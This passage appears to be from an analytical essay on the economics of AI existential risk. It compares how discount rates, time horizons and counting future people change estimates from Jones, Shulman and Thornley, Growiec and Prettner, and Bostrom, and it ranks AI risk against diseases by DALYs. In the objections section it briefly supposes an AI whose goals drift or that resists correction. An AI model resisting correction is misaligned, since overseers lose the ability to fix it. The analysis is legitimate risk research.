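| 100 years | 800 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| 1,000 years | 8 billion | 200 million | 4 billion |

*Expected burden in DALYs of a 0.1% chance in the coming year, without discounting. Recovery proceeds at a steady pace.*

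Over 20 years, extinction is about twice as bad as losing half of humanity, whether or not the population recovers after the smaller loss. Over 1,000 years, it is 40 times as bad if the population recovers, but still only twice as bad if it does not. The dispute about fertility therefore matters only to an evaluator with a long window.

Alexandrie and Eden consider the Malthusian model a poor guide to modern families, who have had fewer children as they have grown richer. The model could apply again if groups with high fertility, or machines that multiply rapidly, use up the available resources. Alexandrie and Eden also describe a case in which even the Barro-Becker model predicts no recovery. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, buildings and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages therefore do not change, people have the same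 number of children, and the population loss is permanent.

From this they argue that preventing such a war could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. Extinction would destroy twice as much, but governments that care mainly about people alive now should already be spending more to prevent it, up to the point where an extra dollar saves as many current lives against either danger. The argument depends on governments actually spending this way. If they neglect extinction risk, as Growiec and Prettner believe, cheap ways to reduce it probably remain, and a donor would do better to fund those first.

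Alexandrie and Eden also apply the idea to saving individual lives. They put the cost of saving a life with bed nets against malaria at about $5,000. Adding $40,000 of capital, the average amount per person worldwide, keeps capital per worker constant, so in the Barro-Becker model the population stays one person larger forever. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the total of $45,000 buys 1,000 expected life-years, at $45 each. With a consequence window of 50 years, the cost is $900 per life-year. They do not claim that the estimate is reliable, because it depends on families responding to wages and wealth in the same way for as long as humanity lasts.

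## What published estimates show when the rate and horizon vary

Early estimates of what preventing extinction is worth relied on a very long future. Jason Matheny used this approach in 2007 to value a defence against asteroids, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied it to biological risk in 2017. By one method, they estimated a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year, counting a million years of future life.

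That price assumes no discounting. At a rate of 1%, the same future is worth 1 trillion life-years instead of 10 quadrillion, so the cost per life-year rises 10,000-fold, to between $180,000 and $500,000. At 5%, it is between $900,000 and $2.5 million. Both ranges assume that the extinction would otherwise happen immediately, and a later date would raise them. Moving from zero to 1% raises the cost far more than moving from 1% to 5% because a 1% rate already gives almost no weight to nearly all of the million years.

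In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to how Matheny used such figures. He counted future generations in full and then compared the cost per life-year with the limits health agencies set for ordinary treatments. They argue that a government that funded everything passing this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Recent studies therefore mostly estimate what prevention is worth to people alive now.

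### A lower risk over the next decade

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

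They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value the reduction, they use the value of a statistical life, which American agencies infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. The calculation has three steps:

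1. A catastrophe kills at least five ninths of the population, so a cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays at once but the benefit comes only after ten years, a 7% discount rate lowers this to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even at the highest official discount rate. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those life-years alone are worth $517 billion.

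The benefit could be delayed by about 17 years at a 7% discount rate, 39 years at 3% and 58 years at 2% before the package failed. The discount rate therefore matters little for a danger expected this decade, but it could decide whether the package fails for one expected in the 2060s. The calculation understates the benefit because it holds the value of a life fixed. If that value rose by 2% a year, the benefit at 7% would be $788 billion.

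In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley give a second, less robust version of the calculation, which values each healthy year at $100,000 instead of valuing whole lives. If everyone died, Americans would lose about 14.6 billion years, or 44 years each, close to the 45 in the standard case. At a 7% discount rate, the reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

This version discounts only the ten-year wait for the catastrophe, not the 44 years that follow. Discounting each lost year from its own date would lower the benefit to about $130 billion at 7% and $340 billion at 3%, so the package would fail at both rates, though it would pass easily with no discounting. The first version avoids the problem because people who decide what to pay for safety have already allowed for how far off their later years are, so discounting those years again would count their impatience twice.

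The assumed effect of the package matters more than either choice. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 points by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They more or less accept that this is a guess, and their own best estimate is 0.5 points. With a life valued at $7 million, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.04 points at a 3% discount rate, or by 0.06 points at 7%. Someone who doubts that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk by even 0.01 points will reject the package whatever the discount rate.

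One published argument for spending on pandemic prevention does not depend on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and outbreaks that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the cost of the proposed pandemic measures. This calculation leaves out extinction and later generations, and the discount rate hardly affects it because the costs and benefits fall in the same year.

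### How much of national income to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) looks for the best level of spending rather than testing one package. It starts from the value Americans place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year of GDP per person. How much spending this justifies depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

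In the model, a society spends *x* per person each year on prevention for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period, a single danger either kills everyone or passes for good. The society chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here *y* is income, *u* is the benefit from what is left to consume, and *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed. The factor β discounts *V* because it comes *T* years later, and Jones sets it at 0.99 for each year. The risk δ falls as spending rises:

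δ(*x*) = δ₀(1 − φ + φe^(−α*x*))

The starting risk, δ₀, is 1% over ten years, which matches the standard case's 0.1% a year. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, which Jones sets at one half, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

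With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Total spending is still higher in the twenty-year case, at about two years' GDP compared with 0.85 in the five-year case, because the society has longer to spend.

Jones never varies the discount factor, but his equations show what would happen.

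| Yearly discount rate | Danger in 5 years | Danger in 10 years | Danger in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
| 3% | 15.2% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| 7% | 11.9% | 9.6% | 3.0% |

*Best yearly spending as a share of GDP. The 1% row gives Jones's published results; the others apply his equations with the value of life held at $10 million.*

For a danger ten years away, raising the rate from 1% to 7% lowers the best level of spending by about two fifths, and spending nothing becomes the best choice only at a rate of about 17%. As in the first version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the effect is small because the $10 million already reflects how people weigh their own later years, so the rate applies only to the years before the danger arrives.

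Counting later generations has a larger effect. When Jones adds one future generation as numerous as the present one, spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the whole future in the standard case is worth 1,000 years of the present population, about 25 times the 40 years that his average American has left. Multiplying *V* by 25 raises spending only to about 48% of GDP, because the first few per cent buy the most safety and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

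### When the best choice is to spend nothing

Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to lower it. Raising the maximum initial risk to 10% lifted the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with no spending to 13%.

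Each run gives the best choice for a society that knows its own risk and how well prevention works, but a real society has to choose before it knows either, so the average of these choices is not the best choice under uncertainty. Averaged over all the runs, the first dollar spent is worth about six dollars, so the third of runs with zero spending do not amount to a one-in-three case for doing nothing.

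Spending is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the first dollar buys between three and four dollars' worth, so spending falls to zero if prevention is five times less effective or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Changing the discount rate within the official range does not bring spending to zero.

Jones notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids. With Ord's figure for natural hazards, roughly 1 in 100,000 per decade, and every other input unchanged, the first dollar would buy less than half a cent's worth of safety, which would imply that governments should spend nothing on looking for asteroids. That seems wrong only because a telescope survey probably removes far more risk per dollar than the baseline assumes. The effectiveness of spending therefore has to be estimated separately for each danger, and for AI there is very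 little evidence to base an estimate on.

### Impatience and the promise of growth

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether a planner acting for humanity should accept it at all. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. If its goals fit human flourishing, consumption grows by 5 to 40% a year instead of 1.75%. If they do not, humanity dies out, at once or later. They use rates of pure time preference from 0.2% to 5%.

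Their first measure is the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, for ever, to remove the danger.

| Pure time preference | 10% risk now, 5% growth | 10% risk now, 30% growth | Certain extinction in 100 years, 5% growth | Certain extinction in 100 years, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 79% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
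| 3% | 71% | 87% | 58% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% | 81% | 11% | 27% |

*Share of consumption, with η = 1.*

The payment falls as the planner becomes more impatient, but by very different amounts. When η is 1, the benefit from consuming *c* is ln *c*, and the payment that removes an immediate risk *p* is

1 − e^(−*p*(ln *C*₀ + *g*/ρ))

where *C*₀ is consumption today as a multiple of the subsistence level. A higher ρ shrinks only *g*/ρ, the part that comes from future growth. The value of living at today's standard stays, and it is large enough to justify paying 66% of consumption however impatient the planner is. When extinction is a century away, the whole loss shrinks by a further factor of e^(−100ρ), which is 0.82 at 0.2% but less than 0.01 at 5%.

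The second measure is the highest risk that the planner would accept in return for faster growth, which impatience can raise or lower. With growth of 30% and η at 1, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 88% if ρ is 0.2%, but only 34% if ρ is 5%. A more impatient planner accepts less risk in this case because extinction would come immediately, while most of the gains from growth would come later.

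If extinction would come 50 years after the takeover, the planner also discounts the harm it would cause. With 5% growth, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 47% to 29% as ρ rises from 0.2% to 1%, then climbs to 56% when ρ reaches 5%. It falls at first mainly because distant growth loses value, then rises because the loss of everything after year 50 matters less. A higher discount rate can therefore favour either caution or haste.

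The highest acceptable immediate risk depends much more on η than on ρ. Growiec and Prettner prefer an η of 1.5, at which extra consumption soon adds very little to welfare. With ρ at 3% and growth of 30%, raising η from 1 to 1.5 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%. When η is 2, that risk is a few in a million or zero.

Much of this caution comes from the value that the model puts on staying alive. In years of consumption, one year of life is worth

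(*C*₀^(η−1) − 1)/(η − 1)

The published results correspond to a *C*₀ of about 47,000. One year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when η is 1, about 430 when η is 1.5, and 47,000 when η is 2. People do not behave as if a year of life were worth 430 years of income. Jones's value of $10 million for 40 remaining years of life implies that each year is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Choosing *C*₀ to match that ratio, with η still at 1.5, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 20%. Changing ρ from 1% to 5% raises it only from 15% to 20%.

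The same problem affects the willingness to pay, though less severely, because those results use an η of 1. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, since the planner would give up at least 12% of consumption to remove the danger completely, even if it were only a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance 50 years later. Unlike Jones's model, theirs does not relate spending to the reduction in risk, so it cannot show how much to spend.

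### Long lives and the best time to launch

Jones (2024) considered AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people should accept fairly large risks if the technology would also reduce mortality. Lower mortality appeals even to someone who gains little from extra consumption, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life.

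Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

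That striking figure depends on leaving out pure time preference. If *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death now and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (*m*₁ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ)

It drops to 69% when ρ is 1%, 44% at 3% and 32% at 5%. A life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 without discounting, but only 1.8 times as much at 3%, because nearly all the added centuries are too far away to count. Someone who uses a high discount rate to play down extinction must also play down the main benefit that Bostrom expects from AI.

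The choice is rarely between now and never, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *s*. The best delay is then

*t* = (1/*s*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + ρ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Pure time preference | 20% risk, shrinking 50% a year | 20% risk, shrinking 10% a year | 50% risk, shrinking 10% a year | 50% risk, shrinking 1% a year |
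|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 years | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | launch now |
| 1.5% | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 3 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 5% | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 56 years |

*Best delay before launch, calculated from Bostrom's formula.*

Discounting delays the launch in this model because it lowers the value of the extra centuries while barely changing the value of the next few decades of ordinary life. The added delay is a year or so in most cases. It is far longer when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, because the expected benefits and harms of launching at all are then nearly equal.

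Bostrom observes that the effect reverses if AI also improves the quality of life enough. This happens because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Suppose that life after a successful launch is twice as good. With a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.2 years without discounting but 6.7 years with a 3% discount rate. Bostrom's equations imply that discounting brings the launch forward whenever quality rises by a fraction greater than (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*s*, which does not depend on ρ. This threshold is 23% if the risk shrinks by 10% a year, but about 240% if it shrinks by 1%.

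Bostrom favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first months after researchers have the finished system to study, so the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. The discount rate matters more if ordinary medicine first lowers death rates to the level he expects from AI. People would then lose little by waiting, and those with a discount rate of 1.5% would often wait much longer than those with a rate of 3%.

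### Objections to an early launch

The most important objection is that Bostrom's analysis counts only living people and leaves the value of later generations for another paper. With each year of delay, about 2.5% of living people lose their chance at a very long life. For humanity as a whole, a year's delay adds only the risk of extinction from some other cause.

Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would make humanity safe for a very long time. The formula still applies, with 0.1% in place of *m*₀, a value close to zero in place of *m*₁, and no pure time preference. With a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years. The choice of whose lives to count therefore changes the best launch date much more than any discount rate does in the same example.

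Bostrom also treats the danger as over once the launch succeeds. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI that starts with good goals could cause extinction decades later if its goals drift or if it resists correction when people find a problem. Adding a 1% yearly chance of this after the launch lowers the acceptable initial risk from 97% to 57% without discounting, and from 44% to 26% with a 3% discount rate.

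These estimates also depend on the assumed lifespan. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33% without discounting and 15% at a 3% discount rate. Discounting more than halves the acceptable risk even though the gain falls within one ordinary lifetime.

Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the date, and warns that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful developers or into military programmes, or could become permanent. These are reasons to be wary of a particular pause, but they apply equally at every discount rate.

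### Comparing the estimates

All these results can be put side by side by changing one assumption at a time.

| Result | Rate of 1% | Rate of 3% | All later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: lowest cost per life-year | $180,000 | $540,000 | $18,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley: value of a 0.1-point cut | $1.15 trillion | $945 billion | $29 trillion |
| Jones: yearly spending, danger in 10 years | 15.8% of GDP | 13.7% | 48% |
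| Growiec and Prettner: payment to remove a 10% immediate risk, 30% growth | 98% of consumption | 87% | already included |
| Bostrom: delay, 20% risk shrinking 10% a year | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 29 years |

*The last column uses a hazard of 0.1% a year and no pure time preference, except that Jones's discount for the ten-year wait stays at 1%.*

Tripling the rate triples the cost in the first row because that estimate gets its value from an endless stream of later lives. The same change lowers the figures of Shulman and Thornley and of Jones by less than a fifth, because they count mainly living people, value those lives in money, and discount only the years before the catastrophe. Lewis's person-affecting estimate also changes little with the rate, since most of the years he counts fall within a few decades.

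A longer consequence window raises the stakes in every study that begins with people alive today, although spending in Jones's model rises only threefold when the stakes rise 25-fold. Shulman and Thornley use an event window of ten years and Jones uses one of at most twenty, so neither study gives a reason to act now against a danger that will arise only in the 2050s. The discount rate would also matter much more for such a danger, as it does for extinction a century away in Growiec and Prettner's results.

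Some of the most important conclusions depend on neither the discount rate nor the time horizon. Whether Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its price depends mainly on whether it reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points or 0.01. Jones finds no case for spending only in runs where the risk is tiny or the measures are ineffective. Growiec and Prettner's very low tolerance for risk comes from η and the value of a year of life, and would hold at any discount rate in their range. In each case, the researchers had to assume the values that decide the result.

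## Ranking AI risk against present diseases

Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimate that diseases and injuries caused the loss of 2.80 billion years of healthy life (DALYs) in 2023, the latest year with global figures. Early death accounted for 1.81 billion of them, and illness and disability for the other 990 million. The total is about 0.35 healthy years lost per person in a population of 8 billion. This loss recurs every year and has hardly changed since 1990, when it was 2.74 billion, because a larger and older population has offset falling rates of disease.

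The largest single cause was ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. It accounted for 193 million DALYs, ahead of disorders of newborn babies (170 million) and stroke (157 million). All cancers together, apart from non-melanoma skin cancers, accounted for 271 million.

Malaria caused the loss of about 42 million DALYs (uncertainty range 17.5 to 77.3 million) in the fifth of countries with the lowest incomes, least schooling and highest fertility. The world total is probably not much higher. Down To Earth's *Malaria cases surge in 2023, but deaths decline to pre-COVID numbers* gives the World Health Organization's count of 597,000 malaria deaths in 2023. Dividing 42 million DALYs by that count already gives 70 years per death, which is plausible for a disease that kills mainly young children. Tuberculosis and HIV each cause the loss of fewer DALYs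 than diabetes, the fifth leading cause at 90 million.

### AI extinction estimates as yearly risks

Statisticians can count deaths from malaria, but estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on expert judgement. Jones's benchmark of 1% over ten years matches the standard case's 0.1% a year, and his range runs from zero to 2% over ten years, or 0.2% a year. A 1% risk spread over twenty years is 0.05% a year.

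Jones also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Spread over a century, a 5% risk is 0.05% a year and a 10% risk is 0.11%. An evaluator who gives every answer equal weight should use the mean, because expected burden is proportional to probability.

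Older estimates are similar. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's 10% for a century combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith put the risk before 2070 at more than 10%, or over 0.2% a year. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was 5%.

Several of these figures include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, so the risk of extinction alone is somewhat lower. They also leave out AI disasters from which humanity would recover. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills one person in a hundred has an expected burden of 36 million DALYs for people now alive, the same as a 0.01% chance of extinction.

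The estimates therefore run from about 0.05% to 0.2% a year. Yearly risks of 0.01% and 0.001% are also worth testing because both are within Jones's range, though near the bottom.

### The threshold probability

The threshold probability is the yearly risk at which AI's expected burden equals that of a disease:

threshold probability = yearly burden of the disease ÷ life-years that extinction would destroy

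If only living people count and there is no discounting, extinction would destroy 360 billion life-years. AI then has a larger expected burden than heart disease if the risk of extinction from AI is above 193 million ÷ 360 billion, or 0.054% (about 1 in 1,900).

A discount rate reduces both numbers in this division. Disability needs no discounting, because the GBD study now bases it on how many people have a condition during the year. The years lost to a death lie in the future, so they need discounting. The formula is the same one used for the life-years lost to extinction, with the number of years lost per death as the horizon.

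A person who dies of cancer loses 26 years on average (271 million DALYs divided by 10.4 million deaths). The calculations below assume a loss of 70 years for a malaria death, 20 for a death from heart disease and 30 for the average death from any cause. They also treat the whole burden of cancer and malaria as early death. At a discount rate of 3%, the burden of heart disease falls from 193 to 148 million DALYs and that of malaria from 42 to 18 million.

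| Disease | Living people only | All future people, 3% | All future people, 1% | All future people, 0.1% | All people, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes together | 0.78% | 0.82% | 0.32% | 0.035% | 0.35% |
| All cancers | 0.075% | 0.071% | 0.030% | 0.0033% | 0.034% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.054% | 0.055% | 0.022% | 0.0024% | 0.024% |
| Tuberculosis or HIV (each) | below 0.025% | below 0.034% | below 0.011% | below 0.0011% | below 0.011% |
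| Malaria | 0.012% | 0.0066% | 0.0038% | 0.0005% | 0.0052% |

*Yearly extinction risk at which AI's expected burden equals the disease's. The first and last columns have no discounting. The malaria figures cover only the poorest group of countries.*

Counting only living people gives almost the same threshold for heart disease as counting everyone at a 3% discount rate. The thresholds differ for malaria, because a child's lost years extend so far into the future that a 3% rate removes more than half of their value. The columns for a 1% rate and a 100-year consequence window are also close, since both value the whole future at 100 years of the present population.

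Each row also gives the range of yearly risk in which the choice of rule can change the ranking. AI outranks heart disease under all five rules if the yearly risk is above 0.055%, and under none if it is below 0.0024%. Between those two figures, the ranking depends on the discount rate, the time window and which people are counted. For all disease combined, the range is 0.035% to 0.82%.

Almost all the estimates of AI risk, from 0.05% to 0.2%, lie above the range for heart disease but inside the range for all disease combined. Someone who accepts them can rank AI above any single disease without first deciding how to value the future, but also needs a view on future people to rank it above all disease combined.

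The thresholds for AI risk in the first column are probably slightly too high, because disease statistics use an ideal lifespan and the standard case does not. If an ideal lifespan added ten years per person, extinction would destroy 440 billion years and the threshold for heart disease would drop from 0.054% to 0.044%. This correction is small compared with the differences between columns.

### AI and disease at three levels of risk

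| | Living people only | All future people, 3% | All future people, 1% | All future people, 0.1% | All people, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, risk of 0.1% a year | 360 | 267 | 800 | 8,000 | 800 |
| AI, risk of 0.01% a year | 36 | 27 | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| AI, risk of 0.001% a year | 3.6 | 2.7 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Malaria | 42 | 18 | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 148 | 176 | 191 | 193 |
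| All cancers | 271 | 188 | 239 | 268 | 271 |
| All causes together | 2,800 | 2,180 | 2,550 | 2,770 | 2,800 |

*Expected burden in millions of DALYs a year, with the same discount rate for AI and disease in each column.*

At a risk of 0.1% a year, AI outranks every individual disease in every column of the table. The margin is smallest under the two most restrictive choices together, counting only living people and discounting at 3%, which the table doesn't show. AI's burden is then between 175 and 200 million DALYs, depending on the population's age distribution. That is about level with all cancers together and above heart disease.

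AI's burden exceeds that of all disease combined in only one column, where it is almost three times as large. AI ranks above all disease only if an evaluator counts future people and discounts them at a rate below about 0.3%, or counts at least 350 years of lost life without discounting. If the extinction hazard is 0.1%, a rate of 0.3% includes only 0.2% of pure time preference. The median economist in the survey by Drupp and colleagues chose 0.5%, which would make AI's burden about half that of all disease and seven times that of heart disease.

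A risk of 0.01% gives mixed results. AI ranks slightly below malaria if only living people count, although the difference is well within the uncertainty about malaria. In the next two columns and the last, it ranks between malaria and heart disease. With a 0.1% discount rate, it is four times as large as heart disease and three times as large as all cancers.

This level of risk also shows why the burdens of AI and malaria need the same discount rate. At 3%, AI's burden is 27 million DALYs and malaria's is 18 million. An analyst who discounts the loss from extinction but uses the published, undiscounted figure of 42 million for malaria will wrongly rank malaria above AI.

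If the risk is only 0.001% a year, AI ranks below malaria in four of the five columns. It ranks above malaria only when all future people are counted at a discount rate of 0.1%, and its burden is still less than half that of heart disease. For AI to outrank heart disease at this probability, the discount rate would have to be below about 0.04%, which requires both pure time preference close to zero and small later dangers. AI would also outrank heart disease if the hazard started at 0.1% and fell tenfold after a century, because AI's burden would then rise to about 730 million DALYs.

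### A catastrophe 10, 30 or 50 years away

The comparison so far assumes that the catastrophe could occur only in the coming year. Shulman and Thornley note that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, although people may also be better prepared by then. Suppose instead that the 0.1% chance of extinction falls in a single later year, and that an evaluator compares it with this year's burden of disease.

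| Pure time preference | This year | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 billion | 7.9 billion | 7.8 billion | 7.6 billion |
| 0.5% | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.1 billion | 990 million |
| 1% | 727 million | 652 million | 523 million | 420 million |
| 3% | 258 million | 189 million | 102 million | 55 million |

*Expected burden in DALYs of a 0.1% chance of extinction at each date, for all future people, with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year.*

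Without pure time preference, a 50-year delay lowers AI's burden by only 5%, which reflects the chance that something else ends humanity first. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, the delay lowers it by about two fifths, but AI still outranks heart disease and all cancers together. At that rate, cancer would overtake AI only if the AI catastrophe were more than a century away.

A 3% discount rate changes the order. AI risk starts well above heart disease but falls below it once the danger is 18 years away. It still ranks above malaria when the danger is 50 years away. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, however, it falls below malaria once the danger is 13 years away.

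The ranking can also reverse for an evaluator who has no pure time preference but counts only people alive today, because fewer of them will still be alive at each later date. If their ages are spread evenly up to 90, the burden of a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe falls below that of heart disease after 24 years.

In both cases, the order changes because extinction in the 2050s is compared with heart disease in 2026. Comparing it with heart disease in the same future year would restore the original order, since pure time preference reduces harms on the same date by the same proportion. Comparing across dates is right for a government deciding whether to spend this year's money on patients or on a danger 30 years away, but it does little to show which problem will be larger when the danger arrives.

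### Which choice moves the result most

| Choice | Change | Largest factor | Smallest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's probability | 0.001% to 0.1% a year | 100 | 100 |
| Later extinction hazard | 0.1% to 0.001% a year | 100 (no pure time preference) | 1.03 (pure time preference of 3%) |
| Consequence window | 20 to 1,000 years | 50 (no discounting) | 2.2 (3% rate) |
| Pure time preference | 3% to 0% | 31 (all future people) | 1.8 (living people only) |
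| People who count | living people to everyone | 23 (0.1% rate) | 1.3 (3% rate) |
| Date of the catastrophe | 50 years away to this year | 4.7 (pure time preference of 3%) | 1.05 (no pure time preference) |
| Discounting the disease | no discounting to 3% | 2.4 (malaria) | 1.3 (heart disease) |

*Factor by which each change raises AI's burden relative to a disease. The hazard is 0.1% a year where the table gives no other figure.*

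Probability comes first because its effect is large and doesn't depend on the other choices. The next four can each change the result by a factor of twenty or more, but only for someone who gives weight to the distant future.

These effects do not simply multiply, because several of the choices remove the same distant years. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.1% raises the burden thirtyfold, and so does lengthening the window from 33 to 1,000 years without discounting, but doing both does not raise it nine-hundredfold. In the table above, the burdens differ by a factor of at most 30 across the five columns and by a factor of 100 across the three probabilities.

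Which choice matters most also depends on how uncertain an evaluator is about AI risk. The estimates from 0.05% to 0.2% a year differ by only a factor of four. If the evaluator is confident that the truth lies in that range, the window, pure time preference and the counting of future people all matter more than probability. Probability matters most if the evaluator thinks the experts' estimates could be ten or a hundred times too high.

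If AI is the only threat, its risk is the same every year and there is no pure time preference, the value of removing the coming year's risk does not depend on the size of that risk. Removing it is always worth one extra year for everyone, or 8 billion DALYs. The tables exclude this case by holding the discount rate fixed while AI risk varies, which assumes that other dangers make up the rest of the risk in later years. An evaluator who lowers the estimate of AI risk should therefore check whether the discount rate should fall too.

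### Why the larger burden may not deserve the next dollar

Expected burden measures what people would gain if a danger disappeared. A donor or government can usually remove only a small part of the danger. In work on COVID-19 with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones found that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. That is also a price for removing the whole danger, so it does not measure how much safety the first billion dollars would buy.

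In Jones's model for AI, the best level of spending, as a share of what society consumes, is the product of three numbers: the risk, the value of the lives at stake and the elasticity of the risk, meaning the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. He considers a risk of 1%, lives worth 180 years of consumption and an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible. With an elasticity of 0.01, the best level of spending is 1.8% of consumption. The first two numbers together are similar to an expected burden, but an elasticity ten times lower would reduce the best level of spending to 0.18% without changing that burden.

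The same idea gives the value of one more dollar. If a problem has a burden *B* and people already spend *X* on it, a 1% increase in spending costs 0.01*X* and saves 0.01*B* multiplied by the elasticity. Dividing the saving by the cost gives

DALYs saved by the next dollar = elasticity × *B* / *X*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $2 billion a year on AI risk and $4 billion on malaria. AI risk has a burden of 360 million DALYs and an elasticity of 0.01, while malaria has a burden of 42 million and an elasticity of 0.5. At the margin, averting one DALY then costs about $560 through AI safety and $190 through malaria control, even though AI's burden is almost nine times as large. If the elasticity for AI were above 0.03, AI safety would be the better use of the money.

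A rougher comparison uses actual costs. Thorstad estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so $1 billion would save 10 million years if they could spend that much at the same cost per year saved. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0028 percentage points to match this. If all future people are included at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a reduction of about 0.00012 percentage points is enough.

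Neither figure depends on the initial probability of extinction, because a given cut in risk saves the same number of expected life-years whether the risk starts at 0.1% or 0.01%. But the burden still limits how much spending can achieve. If the yearly risk is 0.001%, removing all of it for a year saves 3.6 million expected life-years among people alive today, so $1 billion spent on that year's risk could never match the charities. With a high burden, spending on AI can outperform the charities, but whether it does depends on how much the money reduces the risk.

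Shulman and Thornley estimate that their $400 billion package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.00025 percentage points per $1 billion. That is twice the reduction needed at the 0.1% rate, but less than a tenth of the reduction needed if only living people count. The package can still pass an American cost-benefit test, because the United States values a life at far more than it costs to save one from malaria. It also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so it is only a rough guide to spending on AI.

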